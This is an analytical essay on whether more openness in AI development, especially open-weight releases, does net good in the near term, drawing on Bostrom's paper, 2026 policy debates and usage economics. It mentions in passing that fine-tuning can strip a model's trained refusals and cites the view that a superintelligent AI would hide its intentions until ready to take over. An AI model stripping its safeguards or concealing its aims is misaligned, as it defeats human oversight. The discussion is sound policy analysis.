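# Is More Openness in AI Development Beneficial in the Near Term? The Case for It and the Uses That Need Watching

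## What openness in AI development covers

Openness in AI development means releasing AI research, code, data, trained models, safety methods or plans to the public. A closed developer keeps these to itself and offers customers only the use of the finished product. Most developers fall somewhere in between, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much openness is good for society. In 2017 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took up this question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He knew of no earlier academic work that had addressed it directly. He concluded that small steps towards openness by individual developers would probably do some net good in the near term. How widely that conclusion applies depends on what a developer releases and whether it does so by choice.

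### Weights and access

A modern AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train the model, a developer repeatedly runs data through the program, measures how far the output falls short, and changes the weights slightly. What the model learns is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights, the program's architecture (the layout of its calculations), and the code that runs it has a working model. The Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition of open-source software, defines an AI model as these parts together. They don't include the training data, so a developer can release a complete working model without disclosing anything about how it trained the model.

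Most people use a closed model without access to its weights, through the developer's app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. The developer can monitor those requests, refuse some of them and cut off an account. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes in its guide to the terms that the developer also decides whether anyone may alter the model.

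Users of an open-weight model can download the weights and run them on hardware they choose, or pay an outside company to host them. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. A hospital could fine-tune a model on its own records without sending them to anyone. Someone else could fine-tune a model to remove the refusals that the developer trained in, and the developer would have no way of knowing.

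People may have the right to run a model but lack the hardware for it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the Chinese company's newest open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, far too large for a home computer. Smaller models are a real alternative, but they are less capable. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top score on a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores twenty-three points below it.

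### The dimensions of openness

Bostrom writes that a developer can be open about its source code, science (the algorithms and findings behind the code), data, safety techniques, capabilities (what the systems can do) and goals. But unless he specifies otherwise, he uses "openness" more narrowly, to mean releasing all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain as soon as practicable, and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

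Openness, Nick Bostrom writes, is "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", and each dimension comes in degrees. As an extreme case, he imagines a laboratory where webcams and microphones are always on so that outsiders can follow research conversations and management meetings. No leading developer in 2017 came near that, but researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online.

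A developer can therefore be open in one respect and closed in another. Amazon (2026) was open about both the weights and the capabilities of its model Ergo. When it released the weights on 1 December, it also published a long table of test scores, including some on which competitors did better. On one set of scientific computing tasks, Ergo scored 21.3, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 70.2. A company with a closed model could publish the same kind of table, or a detailed account of its safety methods, without letting anyone download the weights.

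Bostrom's list does not include trained weights, which are the centre of today's dispute. He argues that even if everybody had the same algorithms or source code, developers would still differ in their access to computing power and data. Publishing weights removes much of that difference, because anyone who downloads them gets the result of the computing power and data the developer has already used. An argument about papers and code may well hold for weights too, but that needs separate evidence, and the harms to weigh are different.

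### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative sets a stricter standard. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone may use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Since nobody can study or rebuild a system from its weights alone, the definition also requires three sets of materials:

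- the weights and other settings;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third requirement is a compromise. A developer need not publish data that it cannot legally share, but it must describe all the data it used, including where the data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who has helped build such models, uses a simpler and tougher test that requires the weights, training data and code. InfoQ (2024) noted that the definition prescribes no particular licensing mechanism because questions of copyright in data and weights remained unsettled.

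Very few prominent models meet the definition. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the required data recipe. Many would also fail on their licences. Lambert separates permissive licences, such as those on DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, from custom ones that add conditions. Companies that sell access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Users of Meta's Llama 4 must display the words "Built with Llama". Other licences forbid certain uses. Courts have tested few of these terms, and a licence does not physically stop anyone who already has the model file from breaking them.

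Three kinds of release show what the distinctions mean in practice.

A research paper published without code shares the science and nothing else. According to Bostrom, AI companies in 2017 published source code alongside their papers only some of the time. A competent team can rebuild the method from the paper, but this takes time, and the team must supply its own data and computing power. The originator therefore keeps a head start, and readers without those resources can learn about the method but don't get a working system.

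Some developers release a model's weights for download but not its training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading example. Anyone with the hardware can run it immediately and fine-tune it, including people who could never have built it or understood a paper about it. But they cannot trace an odd answer back to the training data that produced it, or check what the developer included and left out. Katie Steen-James argues in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that this lets users exercise the four freedoms only in part, and that the missing part is the one they need to decide whether to trust a model.

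A fully documented release closes that gap. The research institute Ai2 publishes its Olmo models with the training data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers used these to add new information to the training data and watch how the model memorised or forgot it, which they could not have done with the weights alone. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Nvidia has published much of the data for its Nemotron models, but not all of it. For now, the fully documented models matter mostly to science. None of the families that Lambert lists as fully open appears in Amazon's December comparison of leading models.

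### Time horizons and who decides

Bostrom defines his time horizons by what happens in them and gives no dates. In the short term, people spread and apply techniques that already exist. The medium term is long enough for significant new research to be done and put to use. The long term concerns extremely advanced AI, at or beyond human level, and raises problems that hardly arise in the other two, such as whether designers can control such a system and who gets to direct it. "Near term" here means the short and medium term together, up to the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. Fast research shortens this period, so a judgement about the near term may hold for fewer years than its author expected.

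Bostrom also distinguished between one developer choosing to be more open and a general rule that makes all developers more open. A single laboratory might publish more than is good for its profits, perhaps for altruistic reasons, while its competitors do not. A general rule could be a change in patent law, a regulation, or a professional norm. If every company must give its ideas away, each has less reason to pay for research, and that loss could outweigh the gain from sharing. One laboratory's decision to share mostly doesn't change the others' incentives. Bostrom was therefore much more confident about the voluntary case, especially about marginal increases, meaning slightly more openness than there would otherwise have been, which is a different comparison from full openness against full secrecy.

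Today's large releases fit neither case neatly. Amazon and Moonshot published their weights unilaterally, but both companies also sell AI services and had commercial reasons to do it. Amazon says it released Ergo for customers who wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it. The general rule under discussion in Washington in the summer of 2026 would have restricted openness. Mozilla records that policymakers debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

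### Why a release is final

A developer can open a closed model later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Copies sit on machines it does not control, and it cannot find them all, let alone delete them. CSET writes, "Once opened, a model cannot later be closed or effectively contained." Removing the download page or attaching a stricter licence to the next version does not affect existing copies. Published papers and code are equally hard to withdraw, but weights can be used without further research.

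The order of events therefore matters, and some developers now release models in stages. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot had promised the weights for 4 November but not yet released them. In the twelve days between, Moonshot could have changed the model or withdrawn it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) then reported that the files were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Moonshot could no longer do either.

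Any precaution in the model itself has to come before the weights are released. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released its weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company gave Large 4 three more weeks of training before publishing it, which improved its coding and cyber defence scores. These examples don't prove that waiting is always right, and delay keeps the model from everyone who would have used it in the meantime. But a developer can end a mistaken delay by publishing the model, and has no way to reverse a mistaken release.

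### Who releases what in late 2026

The strongest models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that tracks them over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model at 337, roughly three months behind the closed leaders. Ergo, then two days old, was the best open-weight model from the United States at 323, roughly six months behind. Rankings can differ between indexes. On a related index, Willison found Kimi K3.1 Pro second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on the day Kimi was announced, when it was still closed.

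Chinese companies dominate open AI development. Besides Moonshot, the main developers are Alibaba with Qwen, DeepSeek, and Zhipu with GLM. Their models hold most of the top places among the most popular open models on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn survey, and developers have built more than 170,000 variants on Qwen alone. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, by Mozilla's count. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic and leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so its figures mainly describe developers who compare and switch between models. Still, China's position is a reversal from when CSET surveyed the field after a White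 House order of October 2023 and placed the open ecosystem primarily in the United States and allied countries.

American and European companies still release open models, including Meta's Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mistral's Large 4. Several companies release both open and closed models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025 and Google offers the open Gemma 4, but both keep their flagship models closed. Bostrom mainly had in mind an older kind of openness, the free publication of ideas, which is harder to measure than model downloads. Lambert, who builds open models and argues for them, thinks this kind of openness has declined so much that the United States is losing its lead in AI science.

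## The argument that more openness is beneficial in the near term

Bostrom circulated his paper as a technical report in 2016, and a journal published it the next year with the pages on the near term almost unchanged. Those pages are brief because his main interest was the long term. He asks whether openness makes AI develop and spread faster, and whether that speed is beneficial. His answer to both questions is a qualified yes, which depends on five premises.

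### The premises

1. Openness spreads existing techniques faster. One person's use of an algorithm leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so once it is free, more people can use it at little extra cost. Bostrom expected this effect to be small, because so much AI research was already public.
2. A developer that chooses to be slightly more open plausibly speeds up research too. For a general rule, the effect is ambiguous.
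3. Faster AI progress is good in expectation, mainly because it brings economic gains across many sectors.
4. In each area of concern, good effects seem at least as plausible as the harms. The areas are military uses, social control, and accidents in complex autonomous systems.
5. Basic research serves all uses, so a developer can rarely publish what helps the good ones and hold back what helps the bad ones.

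"In expectation" refers to a decision's expected value, which you find by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A decision with a positive expected value can still turn out badly, so one harmful release would not refute Bostrom's claim.

He notes that automated vehicles might eventually prevent many of the estimated 1.2 million road deaths each year, and he cites a McKinsey estimate that put the economic impact of AI-related technologies at several trillion dollars a year by 2025. But he acknowledges that he expects a gain largely by extrapolating from past technological progress and economic growth. Industrialisation imposed heavy burdens on many people at first and later made their descendants much better off, and he treats near-term AI as a continuation of that trend. Anyone who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies in an important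 way has a reason to doubt the extrapolation.

For each area of concern, Bostrom pairs the harm with a benefit. Autonomous weapons might start arms races or make it easier for countries to go to war, but they might also kill fewer bystanders. Better surveillance could help an oppressive regime find dissidents, or help police prevent crime and terrorism. Relying on complex autonomous systems may create new kinds of accident, while better analysis of data may help people spot and reduce such risks. He claims only that the favourable effects seem "perhaps at least equally plausible".

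He also thinks some good effects on jobs and inequality are plausible, but he adds that even if the effects were bad overall, faster growth would most likely outweigh them. He gives no such second argument for weapons, social control or systemic accidents, where the case depends on pairing the harms with benefits.

Bostrom argues that developers cannot simply publish the basic research that helps hospitals and withhold the research that helps armies, so they have to weigh one use against the other. Work on deep learning and reinforcement learning, the main methods of training AI systems, is exciting to him because it looks for general solutions, which could serve both uses. He allows exceptions for releases that are specific enough, such as the code for autonomous weapons. Publishing that code seemed undesirable to him, and he had heard nobody call for it.

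Trained models fall in between because a general-purpose model serves all uses, as a research paper does, but its developer has some control over what it is good at. Moonshot, for instance, cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. A paper describing a better training method can't be limited in a comparable way. How much cutting data helps depends on how easily someone else can train the missing skill back in.

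### What follows from them

Bostrom concludes only that it would probably do some net good in the near and medium term if developers voluntarily became slightly more open about basic research and process innovations (better ways of building AI, as opposed to new products). In the closing pages he goes further and writes that, from a near-term perspective, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable", but this comes in a passage about spreading technology that already exists. On the medium term, he repeats that the effect of outside pressure on developers is ambiguous.

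The argument does not support a law that requires openness, or show that full openness would be better than the present mixture. Small steps toward openness might do good while most developers can still earn money from what they keep private, but might stop doing good once few can. The argument is also about total benefit, so some people may lose even if it is sound. Bostrom thought that displaced workers might need more social support if automation sped up.

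The argument needs more support before it applies to downloadable models. Releasing weights strengthens the first premise because users get a finished product, but users with bad intentions get it too. Bostrom's two questions are about speed, while releasing weights also changes who has the technology and on what terms. If two equally capable models are released on the same day, one for download and one through an API, AI has progressed equally far in both cases, but only the API model's developer can still cut off an attacker. Showing that faster progress is good doesn't establish whether giving up that control is good.

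### Whether harms and benefits cancel out

The weakest premise is that good and bad effects cancel out if they are equally plausible. They may not, because their sizes may differ.

Suppose a new technique has a 50% chance of making the world better by 10 units and a 50% chance of making it worse by 10. Its expected value is zero, so the gain from economic growth can decide whether it is beneficial overall. Now suppose the good outcome stays the same, but the bad outcome has a 5% chance of making the world worse by 500 units and otherwise still makes it worse by 10.

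| Case | Possible outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses of equal size | 50% chance of +10, 50% chance of −10 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| A rare but very large loss | 50% chance of +10, 45% chance of −10, 5% chance of −500 | 5 − 4.5 − 25 = −24.5 |

Good and bad outcomes are still equally likely in the second case. But if economic growth adds a guaranteed gain of 20 units, the total is −4.5, so the technique does more harm than good.

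The numbers are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is to the chance of the large loss. With the same growth gain and a 2% chance of that loss, the total is +10.2. It becomes negative when the chance rises above about 4.1%. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so two reasonable people could agree about growth and that good and bad effects are equally likely, and still reach opposite conclusions.

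There may also be rare, very large gains. A 5% chance of +500 among the good outcomes would restore the balance. But defending Bostrom's conclusion this way requires saying what those gains are and why they are as large as the worst losses, which he doesn't do in his near-term discussion. Some of his own examples suggest the losses could be larger. He mentions that robots able to track submarines might undermine nuclear deterrence, and it is hard to think of a benefit from more accurate weapons as large as the harm from a nuclear war.

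Bostrom defends only small steps toward more openness. Such steps are safer only when they add less to the danger than to the benefits, for example because attackers already have something just as good and ordinary users do not, and this has to be checked for each release. One laboratory's extra paper has little effect on the chance of a disaster, but it also has little effect on growth, and shrinking both effects in the same proportion does not change whether the net effect is good or bad.

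### A provisional conclusion

Bostrom partly answers the objection. He writes that the areas of concern don't change his assessment "at our current state of knowledge", and he asks policy makers to keep monitoring them. His assessment is therefore a starting position that new evidence could overturn, and most of the evidence did not exist in 2017. Someone who learned that one of the harms was far larger than its matching benefit could accept his whole method and still reject his conclusion.

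A provisional conclusion is safe only if the evidence comes in time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which draws on advice from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues for waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He is neutral about open weights and doubts that they will last. But he thinks that governments hate preparing for disasters and react strongly after one happens, so campaigners should push for early action only where waiting for the first incident would be too late. A takeover by superintelligent AI would be such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking would leave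 time to respond, because Alexander expects it to cause billions of dollars of damage and governments to then ban open-weight models long before the internet collapsed.

He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and he expects even a small attack that used AI to provoke a strong reaction. He raises the best objection himself, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

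A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if the models released by then cannot do anything much worse than the attack that prompted the ban.

### Others who favour openness, and their conditions

Many researchers and companies agree with Bostrom that openness has done good. They differ on when it stops doing so.

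Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accepted that open-source development had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI. They expected some "highly capable" models, meaning those that do a broad range of mental tasks about as well as a person or better, to be an exception because releasing them would be too risky, "at least initially". They thought AI in 2023 was arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms, such as new biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure.

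Their main argument was that AI models differ from ordinary software. Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find the flaws and users install the fixes. With a powerful model, attackers can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model to do new harmful things, and study it for weaknesses they would not easily have found otherwise. Defenders need a lot of time and money to research those weaknesses and often have no simple way to fix them. They also can't make anyone install an improved version, and someone who wants to exploit a flaw has every reason to keep the old one.

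Seger and colleagues recommended releasing such models in stages, or giving researchers and auditors special access, rather than keeping them secret, so that society would get many of the benefits at less risk. A model that was too dangerous to release at first might become safe once people had built better defences.

Bengio and colleagues describe how open weights let people with little money adapt models to neglected languages or to specialised work such as taking medical notes. They write that these benefits "may outweigh" the additional risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. They similarly do not extend this judgement to more capable models.

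They also warn about judging each release only by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by half a percentage point. Each looks acceptable compared with the one before, but together they raise the chance by five points. Bostrom's argument about small steps has the same weakness, since it compares each step only with the situation just before it.

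An exception for dangerous models may also last only a short time. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If a closed model is too dangerous to release, someone may still release an open equivalent within about half a year. That gives defenders time to prepare, but governments have to decide quickly what they will do when an open model is equally dangerous.

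Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the company's position on open-weight models on 27 July 2026. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). He said the testing regime would have to include China to be effective.

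Amodei disputed that giving everyone powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Such an attack would be a real-world counterpart to the rare loss of 500 units. The example doesn't show how likely an attack is, and Amodei wants models tested before release to find out.

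Amodei's position leaves unclear whether the most capable open models could be released. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can restrict access or add monitoring, but an open model that fails, and that its developer cannot make safe, would have to stay unreleased. Astral Codex Ten noted that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei had not addressed this directly. Anthropic may oppose a ban on open-weight models as a category and still favour a test that the most capable ones could not pass.

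Amodei was responding to an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the occasion was the debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed the letter, according to Microsoft's count in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

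The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they believe defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that more outside researchers will find more flaws. Closed models can also be stolen or misused, and if everyone depends on a few of them, one failure affects everyone.

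Part of the letter's argument goes further than Bostrom's near-term conclusion, which was about research and process innovations rather than trained models. The signatories also rely on a comparison with open-source software, where openness has often improved security. They do not answer the four reasons Seger and colleagues had given why that comparison fails for powerful models. They name no level of capability above which a developer should keep its weights private. The closest they come to a condition is asking for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would mean acting only after the damage had begun.

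The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that make software for businesses, was still arguing in December that companies across industry sectors benefit from access to open-weight models, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group had set out its reasoning in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (BSA, 2026). Its members build with both open and closed models and want to keep that choice. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, concedes that criminals can misuse either kind, and wants governments to regulate how an organisation uses a model rather than how its developer released it.

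That is sensible for a bank or a hospital, which an inspector can visit. It works less well for an anonymous attacker, who will not follow rules about responsible use and may be impossible to find. Then the developer is the last identifiable party who could have prevented the harm, and it could only have done so before the release. The trade group does support some limits on the most advanced systems, known as frontier models. In a July letter to a Senate committee, it recommended narrow safeguards where these models pose risks to national security (BSA, 2026).

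### Commercial interests

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Companies that sell closed models gain if governments hinder open ones, since a free alternative limits what they can charge. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei denies that he ever aimed to protect American companies from competition.

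Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run these models, and the commentator Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, attributes its chief executive's support for them partly to commercial reasons. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run the models on. Investment firms such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that would rather not pay a rival for access to a model. The trade group's members buy AI as well as sell it, so they benefit directly from lower prices.

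Commercial interests do not always predict who supports openness. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI signed the letter although both offer mostly closed models. OpenAI signed only days after it was reported to be warning officials about open models. Signing may have required little of either company, since the letter does not commit anyone to release anything. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company sees open source as part of "democratizing access", within a national framework that it had not spelled out. Some supporters of openness have no product to sell. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher and former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

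People who would profit from an argument can still be right, but some of their claims deserve more trust than others. Businesses are well placed to know whether open models save them money. Both they and the companies that would benefit from a restriction know much less about whether those models help attackers more than defenders. Independent tests are better evidence on that question than the number of signatures on a letter.

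### The limits of the near term

Bostrom is much more cautious about openness in the paper as a whole than in his pages on the near term. He worries that in the long term, openness makes the race to build superintelligent AI closer, because shared algorithms and code keep more developers near the front.

He gives two examples of why a close race is dangerous. In the first, a developer has a working system but needs six more months to design and test a way to control it. A developer with a large lead could take that time, but one with competitors close behind would lose the lead to somebody less careful if it waited. In the second, a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, so a developer that chose safety would fall behind. With enough competitors, at least one is likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

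The letter's signatories present competition among developers as one of the main benefits of open weights. In the near term it may well be, because it lowers prices. But near the arrival of superintelligent AI, the same competition is Bostrom's greatest fear. He acknowledges that a closer race makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, but he judges that the political effects of a closer race increase the risk of human extinction and comparable disasters on balance.

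Bostrom suggests that a project could get the near-term benefits of openness without the long-term drawbacks by starting open and closing when the danger is near. If advanced AI is reasonably far off, whatever developers publish today will have spread widely by the final stage anyway, so publishing it now hardly affects the race. But he points out that starting open may give up a valuable option, since it is easier to open later than to close. And a developer that keeps the right to close can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, although that promise is one of the main reasons to want openness.

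Openness today might also make later openness more likely, by creating habits and commitments that developers find hard to abandon. Later openness would make the race between developers closer, but it might also make the race less intense, since developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to cut corners.

Alexander thinks the danger from open weights is smaller than it looked in 2016. He and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they imagined advanced AI as an algorithm that anyone could copy and improve. Because progress turned out to need enormous computing power, people who download a model can use it but mostly can't build a better one. He also estimates that the leading closed developers are about six months ahead of the best open models, which gives them time to warn the world of a danger.

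A six-month lead is exactly as long as the pause in Bostrom's example, so the best open model would catch up with a leading developer that paused for that long. By December 2026, one comparison had put the gap at only about three months. The followers might also slow down if they had no stronger model to distill, but a lead of this size still leaves little time for the careful last stage that Bostrom wanted.

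People inside the companies have begun to ask for room to slow down. Willison records that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published four days after the open-weights letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that they wanted the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development. Bostrom's later work also depends on developers being able to slow down. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), under the headline "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth", describes his new working paper, which considers the interests of people alive today, as a case for cautious acceleration. A developer can slow down at the end only if its competitors are far behind or agree to slow down too.

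Whether it makes sense to judge the near term separately depends on how soon the final stage of AI development begins. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. If progress levels off, new research will have years to reach hospitals, factories and schools before superintelligent AI becomes a concern. If it accelerates dramatically, there may be no such period. A paper that a laboratory publishes now could still be useful to its competitors when the final stage begins, so the same release would bring both the near-term benefit and the long-term harm.

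## Whether openness speeds the spread and progress of AI

Openness can affect how quickly people adopt existing AI and how quickly researchers improve it, and these effects can conflict. A low price lets more people use current models, but the profit from a high price funds the development of new ones. Economists use "static efficiency" for how well an economy uses the technology it already has, and "dynamic efficiency" for how well it produces new technology.

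### What a lower price is worth

Economists call algorithms and weights non-rival goods because a million people can use them at once. Running a model is rival, since every answer takes electricity and time on a chip. Existing models therefore do the most good when the price of using them equals the cost of running them. At any higher price, some people go without even though the model is worth more to them than their use would cost.

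Suppose people want Q = 120 − 10P units of a model's output, where P is the price per unit in dollars, and each unit has a running cost of $1. The developer keeps the model closed and sells 60 units at $6 each, close to its most profitable price of $6.50. Those units are worth between $6 and almost $12 each to the people who buy them, so users gain $3 a unit on average, or $180 in total. The developer earns $5 a unit above the running cost, or $300 in total.

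Now suppose the developer releases the weights, and hosting companies compete until the price falls to $1 and nobody makes a profit. People use 110 units and gain $5.50 a unit on average, or $605 in total.

| | Closed, price $6 | Open, price $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Units used | 60 | 110 |
| Users' gain | $180 | $605 |
| Seller's profit | $300 | $0 |
| Total welfare | $480 | $605 |

Users are $425 better off, but $300 of that is money the developer used to earn on the original 60 units. Only the other $125 is new welfare. It comes from the 50 extra units, which are worth $3.50 each to their users on average and cost $1 each to run.

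How much new welfare a price cut creates depends on how much extra use it brings. If people bought the same amount at any price, the whole benefit to users would be a transfer from sellers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used daily price changes among companies hosting the same model to estimate that a 1% price cut raised use of the model at that host by slightly more than 1%. Some of that increase probably came from customers switching hosts, so total use would respond less. But this is a short-run estimate, and the response could grow over time because a company may need months to build a product that only makes sense with cheap AI.

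### How much users could save

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of the money at stake. Nagle and Yue studied prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when the platform handled just under 1% of the market they were trying to measure. Closed models accounted for about 80% of usage, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), and about 96% of revenue, although they cost roughly six times as much as open models.

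Competition between hosts explains much of the price gap. Sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

Differences in quality explained less than one might expect, since open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2024, an open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed model on that test, and a year later it took 13 weeks. Across several tests, the delay was usually three to six months.

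Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that people were using even though a better and cheaper open model existed. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but people used GPT-4.1 far more. They calculated how much users would have saved by switching entirely from each of these closed models to an open alternative. The median saving was 70.6% of spending. In a market estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025, that would save users $24.8 billion a year.

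The $24.8 billion figure measures savings to users, which are different from a gain to society. The calculation multiplies existing use by the difference in price. In the example above, that is 60 units times $5, or $300, all of which moves from the seller to the users. It leaves out the $125 from extra use, which is the only new welfare. So the $24.8 billion could be mostly a transfer, and it excludes the gain to society from cheaper AI.

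Part of the saving might still be a real gain. If an open model needs fewer chips and less electricity for the same work, switching to it frees those resources for other uses. Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition rather than to differences in running cost, but they have only price data, so they cannot separate the two precisely.

The figure assumes that OpenRouter represents the whole market, an assumption they call "very strong". OpenRouter's users can switch models easily and are probably more willing than most to try open ones, which would make the true unused savings larger. But test scores may miss qualities that customers pay for, such as reliability or having someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. The analysis also excludes subscription chatbots and models that organisations run on their own computers.

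Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that Nagle also notes that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching. A company that has built its software around one model may need to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and retrain staff. If switching costs more than it saves, staying with the expensive model is sensible.

A second calculation on the same assumptions found that in 2025 open models were already saving their users between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. That is how much more those users would pay if open models disappeared and they had to buy the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. The saving is much smaller than $24.8 billion, partly because few people used open models and partly because some closed models were cheap too. Some of the $24.8 billion could therefore be saved by moving from an old closed model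 to a newer closed one.

### Use in 2026

Open models have since overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter, where their share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026 (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*, 2026). They also overtook closed models on a platform run by the software company Vercel, where they handled 56% of tokens in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026).

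Much of the growth came from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish a task and resend the earlier instructions and results with each call. By November, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens. Their average request in October was about 24 times as long as a human user's. A token that an agent sends for the fiftieth time is worth less than a token in a new question, so share of tokens is a poor measure of share of value.

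Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, which means that their users pay very roughly eight to ten times as much per token. Even so, open models' share of spending has risen from about 4% in Nagle and Yue's data to more than a quarter. Price seems to matter more than it did in 2025, at least to the developers who use such platforms. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

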